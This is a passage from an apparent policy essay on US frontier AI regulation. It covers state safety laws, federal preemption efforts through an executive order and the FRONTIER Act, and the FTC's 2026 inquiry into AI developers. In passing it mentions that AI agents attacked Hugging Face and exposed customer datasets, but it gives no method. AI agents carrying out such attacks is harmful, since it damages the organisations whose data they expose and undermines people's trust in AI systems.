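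*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad duties for frontier developers, having regulators watch closely how companies carry them out, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. The FTC's Safeguards Rule eventually developed this way, from requiring "appropriate" safeguards to requiring encryption. But the proposal depends on a regulator with enough staff to supervise developers between incidents. An attorney general who investigates only after an attack cannot provide that supervision, and New York's new AI office will be able to provide only part of it.

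### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption, but a president normally cannot do so by executive order alone. On 11 December 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It requires the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that conflict with national policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). States with laws on the Commerce Department's list could lose some federal broadband money.

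The order left SB 53 in force, but the administration has influenced states without winning in court. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that, much like California's, called for a public safety plan and incident reports. The White House told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). State legislators, like companies facing the FTC, can give way before a court rules.

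The Justice Department has since folded the task force's work into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. The new group will also coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its broader duties make it harder to tell how much effort the department will put into challenging state laws.

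The FTC made its own preemption argument in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed statement that companies could deceive consumers by secretly distorting an AI system's answers for ideological reasons. The FTC singled out Colorado's original law and argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides such state laws where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC (2026) replied that complying with a state law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt one. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) also finds no serious argument for preemption in the proposal.

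The FTC's proposed policy statement on the suppression of accuracy would have little effect on the frontier AI laws even if the FTC adopted it. It concerns distorted answers, while SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the proposal would create no binding obligations by itself, and it allows companies to limit their models to prevent cyberattacks.

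Congress could do much more to limit state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, but members of the House have since tried narrower proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

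Those three subjects cover most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state might argue that the word "new" exempts laws already in force, but developers would surely dispute that reading. The bill would not affect generally applicable state law, so California could probably continue its unfair competition and public nuisance suit against OpenAI. A developer could then escape California's specific duty to follow its own framework and still face a lawsuit under one of the state's vaguest laws.

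Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws, an approach called "floor preemption". She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would also require more disclosure and auditing when AI systems help build new models. The original bill had not left committee as of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a law that overrides stronger state protections less likely.

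A federal floor would create its own dispute about wording. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious cyberattacks within seven days, while California kept its 15-day deadline but required reports on more kinds of incident. California's law would be weaker on timing but stronger on coverage. A developer might not know which deadline applied until a court decided whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time.

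Panelists in Washington debated federal preemption of state AI laws on 1 December, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued that companies need a consistent national standard and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

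Schruers's concern about small businesses applies only weakly to the frontier laws, since their main duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The large developers may have a fair complaint about having to use three reporting systems, but they can use much the same framework in all three states. Fiefia's objection is harder to answer, because agents attacked Hugging Face less than a year after California enacted SB 53. A three-year freeze would have prevented legislators from acting on anything learned from the attack.

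### The FTC's own inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation began during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers. In October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. It also planned to question senior executives, according to a source cited by Engadget.

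These requests would let the FTC plead a case much as it did against Wyndham, by comparing a company's safeguards with its promises. Deception looks easier to prove than unfairness here too. For an unfairness claim, the FTC must show substantial injury to consumers, and Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July attack had not affected customer data. There may be better evidence of injury to Hugging Face's customers, because the agents opened five of their datasets, but the FTC would still have to show what harm that caused.

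ABC News notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but a first violation of Section 5 normally carries none, so a settlement would probably require safeguards and outside assessments. The FTC could make those terms specific, as it did with DealerBuilt, and other developers would study them closely. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may be reluctant to impose terms that slow development, because he belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

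A federal settlement would not necessarily end the states' cases. The FTC and three states each obtained separate terms from Illuminate, and the company had to satisfy all of them. If OpenAI faced similar cases, a federal order could set testing and monitoring requirements while California sought money that the FTC could not seek.
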